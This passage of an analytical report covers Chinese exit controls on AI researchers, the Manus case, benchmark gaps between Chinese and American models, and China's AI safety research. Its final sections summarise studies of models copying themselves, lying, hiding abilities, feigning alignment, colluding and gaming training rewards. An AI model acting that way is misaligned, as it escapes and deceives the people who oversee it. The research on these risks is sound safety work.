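For years, China has restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state firms, along with their families. State firms also keep the passports of senior executives. These controls mostly come with the job, so a physicist who joins a nuclear laboratory can expect them. The AI list also includes people at private firms, and officials reportedly choose people for their importance to the country, not just their rank or employer. A young engineer at a startup therefore can't tell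 in advance whether success will put them on the list. It is also unclear which agency decides, because Bloomberg's sources mention only "relevant authorities".

### The September 2026 exit rules

Premier Li Qiang signed the new regulation on 22 July 2026, and the government published it on 31 July, according to The Star's *China to tighten entry and exit controls from Sept 15* (2026). Article 4 allows exit bans on Chinese citizens for three reasons, according to the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026).

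| Reason | Who decides | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Police detention for border offences, such as getting travel documents by fraud | Immigration authorities | 6 months to 3 years |
| Unlawful acts abroad that endanger national security and interests | A State Council department or a provincial government | 6 months to 3 years after return |
| Breaking rules on export control or technology trade in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another State Council department | No fixed limit |

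Article 6 entitles the person to written notice of the facts, reasons and legal basis behind the ban, and of how to challenge it. The authorities can withhold this notice if giving it might affect national security or a criminal investigation, an exception that could easily apply to a case about advanced AI.

Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, point out that the third reason requires an actual violation. The authorities may not stop someone from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer, and the regulation creates no general system of exit approval. If they are right, the regulation can't be the legal basis for the list that Bloomberg described. CISTEC, a Japanese organisation that advises on trade security, reads Article 4 more broadly, as a clear basis for stopping people from leaving if they may endanger national security, even if they haven't broken export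 rules. The wording supports Song and Guan's reading. But officials could instead rely on an older law, in force since 2013, that lets State Council departments stop any citizen from leaving who may endanger national security and interests.

Song and Guan, writing about public officials, explain that border officers enforce a formal exit ban, while failing to get an employer's approval to travel is generally an internal matter. It isn't clear what would happen to a DeepSeek engineer on the list who tried to leave the country without permission.

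The new exit rules could soon affect more AI staff. In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the weights and source code of some of the largest and best models, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Under the proposal, an engineer who passed such code to a foreign company without a licence would break export rules and could receive an exit ban. The proposal exempts open-source technology and research already in the public domain, so a talk about a published paper should be safe. Discussing unpublished work might not be, since Song and Guan advise firms to check whether even a conversation could count as transferring controlled technology.

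### The Manus case

The authorities had imposed exit bans on AI founders before the new regulation existed. Butterfly Effect, a Beijing startup founded in 2022, launched Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks for its users, in March 2025. State media celebrated it, and in May the American investor Benchmark led a $75 million funding round. The US government then investigated Benchmark under its limits on investment in Chinese technology. A source told AFP that this investigation was the main reason the startup moved to Singapore in mid-2025, according to Anews' *Caught between great powers* (2026). The company laid off dozens of staff in Beijing and Wuhan and blocked Chinese users.

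In December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying Manus for a reported $2 billion. Early in March 2026 China's economic planning agency summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing. After the meeting, officials told them not to leave the country, according to a Financial Times report summarised in FrenchWeb's *La Chine interdit de sortie de territoire les fondateurs de MANUS*. They faced no charges and could travel within China. On 27 April the agency announced that it was prohibiting the purchase, and the parties had to undo it.

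Officials presented this as routine law enforcement. A commerce ministry spokesman said the government supports international business if companies follow Chinese law, according to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*.

Manus became independent again on 1 September. Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars* (2026) reported that both founders appeared at a product launch in Singapore that month. *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控*, in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, cited informed sources who said that the authorities had lifted both men's travel restrictions. On 8 October the company announced that it had raised more than $500 million at a valuation of $4 billion. The investment firms Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, and AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) lists Tencent among the other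 investors. All 17 jobs Manus advertised on the day of the announcement were in Beijing.

The exit bans look more like leverage over the sale than punishment. Officials imposed them while reviewing the deal, and the founders could travel again after the companies had undone it. Stefanie Kam, a researcher at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told Lianhe Zaobao that Beijing objected to the American buyer, not to Manus's business. Still, two people who faced no charges could not leave China for months. Other founders have learned that Beijing can still act against them if they move a company to Singapore.

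### Protecting technology or punishing opinions?

Officials and Bloomberg's sources say the controls are meant to stop technological know-how from reaching the United States, as American companies offer leading researchers enormous salaries. The commerce ministry also says its proposed export controls would prevent misuse and keep AI under human control.

None of the reports describes officials putting an AI researcher on the list for their opinions. A loyal party member who knows how to train a leading model is more likely to need approval to travel than an outspoken lecturer who doesn't. The travel controls are therefore weak evidence that China punishes AI researchers for their views, although courts do imprison critics in other fields.

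Controls meant to protect trade secrets could still become hard to separate from political ones. Article 4 covers unlawful acts abroad that harm China's "interests", and a court has already imprisoned a student after he joined pro-democracy protests in Australia. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, warned that security offences "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). A researcher who needs permission for every conference has a reason not to annoy the officials who grant it. That could lead to self-censorship even if officials only meant to protect trade secrets, though nobody has measured whether it does.

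### Where Chinese AI researchers work

Damien Ma and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, traced the education and careers of researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For every 30 Chinese researchers working in the United States in 2025, only one researcher had moved the other way, according to EdexLive's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives*. The ratio mainly shows how few foreigners China attracts, despite a new visa for scientists and large research grants. It doesn't measure how many people now leave for each one who arrives, because the 30 left China over many years.

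The study also found that more researchers who trained in China now stay there. An earlier version, which Ma's team produced at the think tank MacroPolo, found that the share of NeurIPS authors working in China rose from 11 to 28 per cent between 2019 and 2022, while the share working in the United States fell from 59 to 42 per cent. In 2022, 47 per cent of NeurIPS authors had taken their first degree in China. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford found in 2025 that more than half of the DeepSeek researchers they traced had never studied or worked abroad.

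Some senior people have also returned to China. VietTimes' *Doanh nghiệp Trung Quốc tung đãi ngộ gì để nhân tài AI* reports that Wu Yonghui left a research vice-presidency at Google DeepMind in February 2025 to lead ByteDance's model research. Tian Yonglong, who had worked at Google and OpenAI, joined Tencent in mid-2026, around the time the approval requirement became public. The controls haven't stopped every return, though Tian may have decided to move before the requirement was public.

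None of these figures can measure the effect of the controls, because the approval requirement began in 2026. Authorship is also a poor measure of attendance, since a researcher who can't travel can have a co-author present the paper. There seem to be no public figures comparing Chinese attendance at foreign AI conferences before and after the requirement.

### Fewer departures, but fewer returns

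The controls help Chinese AI if they keep researchers who would otherwise leave, but harm it if they discourage others from returning or joining Chinese firms. Suppose the controls cover 200 researchers, 5 per cent of whom would otherwise leave each year. If the controls stopped all of them, China would keep 10 researchers a year. But if 300 researchers would normally return from abroad each year and the controls deterred 4 per cent of them, China would lose 12.

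These numbers are invented, and keeping 10 of the country's best engineers could be worth losing 12 less experienced ones. But the example shows how a short list can lose more people than it keeps. It can retain only the people on it, but it may deter anyone who hopes to become important enough to be added. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, that China had done a "very good job" of bringing talent home but that these might now be "one way journeys". Bloomberg also noted that engineers with global ambitions may go abroad earlier, before officials take an interest in them.

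The controls also reduce contact with foreign colleagues for researchers who have no plans to emigrate. These researchers can still read foreign papers and hold video calls, so they mostly miss tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working and talking together. For example, a researcher might learn over dinner at a conference that another laboratory had tried an idea for six months and given up, a kind of failure that papers rarely report.

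Conversations with foreign researchers carry information both into and out of China, and officials want to stop the outward flow. A country that is far behind has more to learn from these conversations than to give away. As Chinese laboratories catch up, they have more secrets to protect, so the controls make more sense to the government now than they would have five years ago. The controls would still hurt Chinese research if the next big idea came from abroad.

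### American limits on the same exchange

The United States also restricts many of these contacts. Since 2020 it has refused visas to many Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to universities it associates with China's military. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department's China Initiative investigated academics over their ties to China, and prosecutors later dropped several of the cases. In September 2025 the Trump administration imposed a $100,000 fee on many new applications for the H-1B visa, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) notes that American companies now find it harder to hire foreign researchers.

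Chinese and American travel limits mostly affect different people. Chinese approval rules apply to founders and leading engineers, while American visa rules are a bigger obstacle for students and junior staff. *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes an analyst named Li, who expects elite researchers to keep the connections they need to cross borders, while students and mid-career engineers move less. Li may be too optimistic about elite researchers, given the Chinese controls.

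American limits also differ from China's in that they mainly restrict who may enter the country and work there. An American engineer at a private AI company doesn't normally need government permission to take a holiday abroad.

American visa rules make it harder to judge the effect of China's travel controls. If more Chinese researchers stay at home after 2026, Beijing's controls may have kept them there, but the visa rules may also have left them without a better option abroad. Ma's data can't yet separate the two effects, since many of the researchers in it chose where to study or work years before either government tightened its rules.

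## How Chinese AI has performed under these limits

On most broad tests, the best Chinese AI models do about as well as the best American ones did four to eight months earlier. Chinese companies built these models despite content rules, a filtered internet and universities that answer to party committees, which shows that an unfree country can build strong AI. It is much harder to tell whether a freer China would have built better models.

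### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI, an American research organisation, combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its *Open-weight models* lists newer estimates, including one for hacking. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) used the ECI and a rival index from the company Artificial Analysis to assess where Kimi K3 stands. Moonshot, a Beijing company, announced that model in July 2026. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives more recent Artificial Analysis scores. Stanford University's AI Index compares models using votes from Arena, a site where users choose between two anonymous answers.

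The British and American governments also test the models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The American tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its parent agency, NIST, describes CAISI as part of an effort to advance American leadership in AI, so CAISI has some reason to stress Chinese weaknesses.

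| Who measured, and when | What they compared | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to December 2025 | Best Chinese and American models on the ECI | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Stanford AI Index, March 2026 | Best Chinese and American models on Arena | 2.7% |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best models, several subjects | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models on the ECI | 4 months on average |
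| AISI, July 2026 | Leading open-weight and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 and earlier American models on the ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | The same on the Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Ahmed, November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index | 47 points against 65 |

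Some of these estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons are similar in practice because the leading open-weight models now come from China (Lambert 2026, *Open models in perpetual catch-up*).

### Why the measures disagree

The percentage gaps are the least useful figures, because they depend on where a scale starts. Arena scores are around 1,500, so a gap of 2.7 per cent is about 40 points, and users would prefer the higher-scoring model about 56 per cent of the time. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, the gap would shrink to 1.6 per cent although neither model had changed. On the Artificial Analysis index, a score of 47 is 28 per cent below a score of 65.

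Percentages can still show a trend if the method stays the same. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put the gap at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May and 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, reported a gap of around 3 per cent.

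A gap in months is easier to interpret. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculates it as

gap = D − T

where D is the date a model came out and T is the earliest date on which a closed model scored at least as well. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older, on the Artificial Analysis index. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 when the best American model already scored 60.

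Because progress comes in jumps, even a single index can give different estimates of the lag. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months, or 8 ECI points, for open-weight models. But the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points is nearly seven months of progress.

Kimi K3's ranking also depends on which tests an index uses. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3 is very good at them. The ECI uses an item response model, like the one behind the Academic Freedom Index, to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. Kimi K3 does worse on the ECI partly because it is weak at advanced mathematics, where scaling01 found it behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

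The gap also tends to be bigger on long tasks than on short ones. AISI gave models 70 short hacking problems, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as American models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short problems.

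At the other extreme, easy tasks can show no gap at all. Bloomberg Businessweek asked seven models to build a website for an imaginary coffee shop, in an article that El Financiero republished as *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026). Most of the sites worked perfectly, but Kimi K3 cost $11.91 and Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $48.99. A business that needs such a website has little reason to pay for the American model, even if that model is much better at mathematics.

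People often confuse a model's scores on key benchmarks with its hacking skills. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking skills. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) notes that Kimi K3 rivalled leading American models on key benchmarks ten weeks later. But when the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together, it was far behind those models at offensive hacking, according to The Decoder. Its release therefore didn't refute Amodei's estimate.

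### Papers and methods

China produces more AI research than any other country. According to the AI Index's 2025 edition, it accounted for 23.2 per cent of AI publications in 2023 and 22.6 per cent of citations, while the United States accounted for 13 per cent of citations. But American institutions contributed to 50 of that year's 100 most-cited papers, compared with 34 for Chinese institutions.

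Packer and Huang (2025) report in *Can China's universities power it to victory in the global AI race?* that China was the origin of 61 per cent of AI patents in 2022 but still struggled to achieve global impact through citations. The AI Index figures suggest that this judgement of China's impact is too harsh, because its share of the top 100 papers was larger than its share of all papers.

Foreign laboratories have also adopted Chinese methods. DeepSeek's researchers published one of them, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in 2024. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a program scores each one. The method then compares each score r with the group's average:

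A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / sd(r)

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and the others less likely. For example, if one of four answers is right and scores 1 while the rest score 0, the right answer has an A of 1.73 and each wrong one has an A of −0.58. GRPO saves a lot of computing power because it doesn't need the second large model that a common older method used to predict how good an answer would be. The French company Mistral used a version of GRPO to train its first reasoning model, Magistral, and the American non-profit Ai2 used another for Olmo 3. Mistral also adopted DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs for long texts.

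These methods make existing kinds of AI cheaper rather than creating a new kind, but they are evidence against the idea that Chinese researchers only try what others have shown to work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that a shortage of computing power pushes companies to take more risks on new algorithms, while companies with larger training runs lose more when an experiment fails.

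### Forecasts that China would not compete

*Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a post on the reasoning and AI risk forum LessWrong, collects forecasts that underestimated China. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, had said that non-Western countries posed no appreciable risk. He replied that this was one line from a podcast two years earlier and that the world had since got worse. The user Eva_B had written that China had neither the resources nor the interest to compete with the United States on AGI. One commenter understood Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, to mean that China would prefer narrow AI, which the party could control.

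None of these forecasts clearly depends on the idea that unfree researchers can't invent things. Eva_B argues from resources and motives, Yudkowsky argues from the party's wish for control, and Leahy's remark gives no reason. Xu Chenggang's prediction about censorship and Chinese language models is the clearest failed forecast about freedom.

Commentators in China also had doubts. ChatGPT appeared five years after the government launched a national AI plan, and they asked why such breakthroughs weren't happening at home (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, *Beyond DeepSeek*).

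A participant in the LessWrong discussion defended the forecasts, arguing that China still lacks computing power, that the party still values stability, and that everyone expected China to follow closely. The first point is right, but the last is hard to reconcile with Leahy's remark. Other people have overestimated China. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans who expect China to overtake the US often confuse its ambitions with its achievements.

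### Would a freer China have done better?

China has built strong AI, which disproves the claim that an unfree country can't. Its results don't show whether political control has held back that work, because no one can observe how Chinese AI would have done with more political freedom.

The French company Mistral offers a rough comparison, because it works in a free country but has far less computing power than the American leaders. Its Medium 3 model, released in May 2025, scored 134.9 in Epoch AI's data, and the March 2025 version of DeepSeek's V3 scored 136.5. Neither was a reasoning model. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the two were about equal, and France's greater freedom gave Mistral no visible advantage. But this is only one pair of companies, and they differed in many ways besides how free their countries are.

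Competition may matter more than political freedom. Gul (2026) writes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the United States has three leading AI companies, while China has a changing group of dozens of strong ones. The party has let these firms enter the market without allowing political opposition, so the easy entry that Aghion, Alesina and Trebbi credited to democracy can exist without democracy.

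### Chips, money, data and copying

Computing power is the strongest rival explanation for the remaining gap. The United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

A rough calculation shows how large a gap this could cause. Researchers commonly estimate that the computing power in leading training runs grows about fivefold each year, and that better algorithms make the same power go about three times as far. Together, these changes multiply effective computing power by 15 a year. A company with S times less of it, but equally good algorithms, would therefore be behind by

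months = 12 × ln(S) / ln(15)

A tenfold chip shortage would imply a lag of about ten months. Developers can partly offset the shortage through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that this can make training several times more efficient. If distillation cut the effective shortage from tenfold to threefold, the lag would be about five months, close to the lag on most of the measures. The chip shortage, partly offset by distillation, could therefore explain the whole gap, but the inputs are too uncertain to rule out that political control adds a month or two.

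Nobody outside China's AI companies knows how much they copy from other companies' models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens (pieces of text) this way, while researchers have used about 4 billion to distill DeepSeek's R1 into other models. Ahmed says Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind because of a crackdown on distillation, export controls and China's less mature chips. Copying may make up for some of the text that Chinese developers must filter out, so a shortage of data probably explains less of the gap than a shortage of chips.

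Chinese companies also have far less private investment and revenue. 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. Chinese companies give away many of their best models, which makes it harder to earn money from them. Epoch AI reports that junior researchers at DeepSeek earn about half as much as those at OpenAI and Anthropic, even after adjusting for prices. Lower pay could explain why some researchers leave, although Packer and Huang report that many also choose Europe and Singapore because research seems freer there.

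No published study appears to separate these causes from political control. Epoch AI considers computing power, copying and pay, but not limits on inquiry. Comparing the two countries can't separate the causes, because China has both less freedom and fewer chips. China's political system changed little between 2023 and 2025, while the gap varied from four to 14 months, so something else probably caused most of that variation. But political control could still have added a fairly constant amount to the gap.

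The causes are also connected. Investors put less money into Chinese technology after the party's campaign against internet companies, so political control caused part of the funding gap. American export controls are partly a response to China's military ambitions and its rivalry with the United States. Authoritarian rule alone doesn't explain them, since Washington has approved sales of advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates, which is also authoritarian.

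### Is following easier than leading?

People who think political control holds back Chinese AI can reply that these results only show China can follow. Following is easier in at least one way, because the leader has already shown which ideas work. OpenAI previewed o1, the first widely known reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released its own, R1, four months later. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a repeating cycle in which a leading company makes a breakthrough and others replicate it and close the gap.

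This reply fits the record so far. In Epoch AI's data from 2023 to December 2025, every model that set a new high on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) was American. But it is still a considerable achievement for Chinese companies to follow this closely, and no company in Europe or Japan has done better. Companies with more compute are also better placed to make discoveries because they can run more experiments, so America's record of breakthroughs doesn't show that freedom is the reason.

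The argument needs a clear test, or its supporters could dismiss any Chinese success as mere following. GLM-5.2 has already led a ranking for agentic coding and Kimi K3 has led one for web design, so first place on a single benchmark is not enough. China would be leading if its models repeatedly topped a broad index and American companies needed months to match them, or if a Chinese laboratory introduced something as important as reasoning models and American companies had to copy it. One such breakthrough would refute the claim that China cannot originate a new paradigm, but it would not refute Guo and Xu's claim, which is about a series of breakthroughs.

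A slowdown in the United States could also test how much Chinese AI progress depends on following American companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all backed some form of slowdown, according to El Financiero. If they released no better models for a year and Chinese companies kept improving at the same rate, it would mean that Chinese progress depends less on following them than many people think. If Chinese progress also slowed, it would suggest that Chinese companies rely heavily on American advances, though a chip shortage could also slow them down.

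## What AI safety research is done in China, and who directs it

Chinese researchers now publish often on how AI could deceive people, copy itself or help someone make a weapon. Most of them work at universities or state-backed laboratories, and internet regulators and police officials help write the field's technical standards.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and appears in the usual terms for food safety, cybersecurity and national security. The newsletter ChinAI translates it as "safety/security". An official plan for AI *anquan* can therefore cover systems that escape human control, stolen data and chatbots that criticise the party.

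Political censorship counts as safety work under this definition. A chatbot must pass an *anquan* assessment before release. The assessment's 31 risks concern what the chatbot writes, so a developer can pass without testing whether the model would hide its abilities or copy itself to another computer. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* (July 2026), one contributor thinks the government doesn't check new models for hacking or biological skills either, although its interest in monitoring them has grown.

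Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) cites research that found a growing number of political requirements in China's technical standards for generative AI. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) calls key parts of the state's approach "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". Anyone who counts every Chinese document on "AI safety" will overestimate how much work China does on catastrophic risks.

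### The main groups

Shanghai AI Lab is one of the most active safety research organisations in China. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* credits it with much of the country's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, often warns about AI, but the academy has not produced much safety research.

Several university teams work on AI safety. Pan Xudong and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) that an Alibaba model copied itself in 90 per cent of trials and a Meta model in 50 per cent. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences leads a team in Beijing that published a set of tests for the most advanced models (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, *ForesightSafety Bench*, 2026). Zeng lists five affiliations on that paper, so counting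 institutions makes the field look larger than it is.

Concordia AI, a social enterprise that describes itself as independent, tests models on its own monitoring platform and reports on the field in a newsletter. It also writes guidelines with AI developers, including one risk management framework with Shanghai AI Lab and another with Zhipu, now called Z.AI (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026). Zhipu releases powerful open-weight models, so it has a commercial interest in how strict the second framework is.

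The China AI Safety and Development Association, whose Chinese name translates as "China AI development and safety research network", began work in February 2025. According to the Carnegie Endowment, it describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and US safety institutes. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reported that in July 2025 the association hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference, a large annual event in Shanghai.

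Companies do some safety work too. In October 2026 Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported on a new safety department at ByteDance and on DeepSeek's efforts to stop AI agents from gaming the scores used to train them.

Chinese researchers also have foreign partners. China nominated a member of the expert panel for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs.

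### Who sets the agenda

The Cyberspace Administration of China, which enforces the content rules for chatbots, also guides national policy on AI safety. Two bodies under it, the standards committee TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre, published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Experts from leading laboratories contributed to the framework.

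Scientists and security officials also work together in a new AI safety standards group, which first met in March 2026. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, chairs it. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* lists his four deputies, who come from the emergency response centre, the state think tank CAICT, a research institute of the police ministry, and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which foreign analysts link to the Ministry of State Security. At the first meeting, Zhou called for work on the risks of advanced AI before they appear. His deputies have less reason to propose testing whether the police's own AI is dangerous.

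CAICT also tests models itself. In its 2025 evaluations, all 15 models made things up more than 10 per cent of the time, and in 2026 it invited companies to register for a new round, according to ChinAI. Standards writers have also begun to address AI agents. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a 90-page report that lists 11 threats from agents and proposes eight new standards.

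Official views on loss of control have changed. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a major state-affiliated think tank had ranked the risk a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon. In July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference that AI must always remain under human control, and by September the regulator was warning about loss of control and biological risks. Scientists had warned about loss of control for years and may have helped persuade the leadership, but their influence is hard to trace from outside. A ChinaTalk contributor points out that everyone with enough technical knowledge to brief the government has a stake in the AI race.

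### Shanghai AI Lab's tests of 18 models

The best-known Chinese safety study is Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The researchers tested 18 models, eight Chinese and ten Western, and sorted the results into three zones. Developers can release models in the green zone with routine monitoring. Models in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and limited release, and development or release of models in the red zone should stop. No model reached the red zone.

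| Risk | What the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Breaking into servers and exploiting real software flaws | All green |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Knowledge of hazardous substances and laboratory methods | Most may be yellow |
| Persuasion | Changing the opinions of people and of other models | Most yellow |
| Deception | Lying under pressure and hiding abilities | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
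| Uncontrolled AI research | Pretending to share the developer's goals | All green |
| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Fraud by groups of AI agents in a simulated social network | No zone given |

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the tests in his newsletter (*Import AI 422*). The hacking tests included nine scenarios built on real software flaws, and no model could carry out an attack from start to finish. The persuasion experiment involved about 9,000 people, and the more capable models changed more minds. In biology, the leading models beat human experts at finding errors in laboratory instructions. Most models also answered openly harmful questions about chemistry.

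Clark found that the risks matched those in the safety reports of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google almost one for one. Some of the conclusions matched too. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent that July. Shanghai AI Lab was just as cautious about these weapons. Beating experts on a written test doesn't show that a model could guide a beginner through laboratory work, and its researchers wrote that firmer claims would need more detailed study.

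Clark thought two of the deception tests were badly designed. The test for lying seemed mostly to measure whether a model tells users what they want to hear, and the test for hidden abilities measured how well it follows instructions. He also noticed that the researchers, unlike many Chinese companies, hadn't tested whether models follow party doctrine. Researchers can therefore study catastrophic risks separately from censorship, even though *anquan* covers both.

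The researchers also reported faults in Chinese companies' models. Alibaba's Qwen models showed the greatest risk of copying themselves uncontrollably, and DeepSeek's R1 showed the most collusion. The report names its authors, and their director later chaired the national standards group. This is strong evidence that some researchers in China can publish serious faults in leading Chinese models. It is weaker evidence that they are independent, because the state backs the laboratory and none of the findings concerned the government's own systems.

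A second edition followed in February 2026 (Shanghai AI Lab, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, 2026). It added harder hacking tests, examined "mis-evolution", in which AI agents change for the worse as they add to their own memory and tools, and proposed ways to reduce the risks. The green results from 2025 don't apply to current models. In August 2026 Concordia AI reported that its risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

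### What three leading scientists think

Huang Tiejun, who is also a professor at Peking University, wrote in 2015 that machines might one day surpass the human brain and that nobody could know whether they would be "angels or devils". In 2021 he and six colleagues published a paper that attributed the risks of AGI to models that people can't interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and machine consciousness that people can't control. In 2023 Huang signed an international open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. He later said that people should build stronger shields instead of blunting the spear. He has also called for spending as much on managing AI's risks as on developing it, but doubts that this will happen.

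Zhou Bowen is best known for his "AI-45° Law". He argues that a model's safety and abilities should improve at the same rate, which would appear as a 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other. He wants developers to build safety in from the beginning instead of adding it to a finished model. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes his main example, a model called SafeWork-R1, as unconvincing because its training doesn't differ much from that of other leading models.

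Zhang Bo, who helped found the AI field in China in 1978, teaches at Tsinghua University. In 2022 he said people had already lost control of quite primitive machines, though they had expected this to happen only when machines became about as clever as humans. He meant neural networks whose behaviour nobody can fully explain or predict. At that time he dismissed the danger that people would use AI to make weapons and worried more about fraud with faked video. He thinks people will lose control of machines that surpass human intelligence, and that such machines need restrictions. Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress the risks.

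The essay finds some of these ideas vague, as if no one had seriously criticised them. This may be because Chinese scientists avoid criticising prominent colleagues, but the field is also small, so few people could do it. The three men mostly discuss machines that fail or escape control, criminals who misuse AI, and unfair algorithms. None of the statements in the essay is about harm the Chinese state might do with AI.

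### What students think

*Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024) reports an April 2024 survey of 1,028 students, about half from Tsinghua and half from Peking University. It compares their answers with American polls that used similar but not identical questions.

| Statement | Students who agreed | Students who disagreed | American adults who agreed |
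|---|---|---|---|
| Developers should pause large AI systems for at least six months | 35% | 43% | 51% to 61% |
| AI will do more good than harm | 80% | 7% | 35% |
| I worry about AI's effects on my daily life | 31% | 49% | – |
| The government should regulate AI | 85% | 6% | 55% to 82% |
| AI will be safe without US–China cooperation | 26% | 61% | – |
| AI could threaten the human race | 17% | 64% | 44% |
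| AI will one day be more intelligent than people | 50% | 33% | 67% |

The students ranked AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. When Corvino and Li asked which AI risk concerned them most, more students chose surveillance or loss of privacy than any other risk.

Fear could have affected some answers. The survey was anonymous, but students gave their WeChat IDs to get paid, and support for regulation and for cooperation with the United States both match government policy. Many Americans also want regulation, though, so the 85 per cent figure isn't necessarily a result of fear. The answer on surveillance is harder to dismiss as a show of loyalty, although the question didn't specify who was doing the surveillance. The students also came from two elite universities, so they don't represent the whole country.

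### Which subjects are open

Loss of control appears to be the subject that researchers can study most freely. Besides the work at Shanghai AI Lab and Fudan, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* lists a Chinese paper that measures how likely AI agents are to copy themselves. In July 2026 a philosopher at Fudan led a report on the ethics of AI far more intelligent than people (CGAIG, *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, 2026). Xi has now raised the subject himself, which makes it even safer to study.

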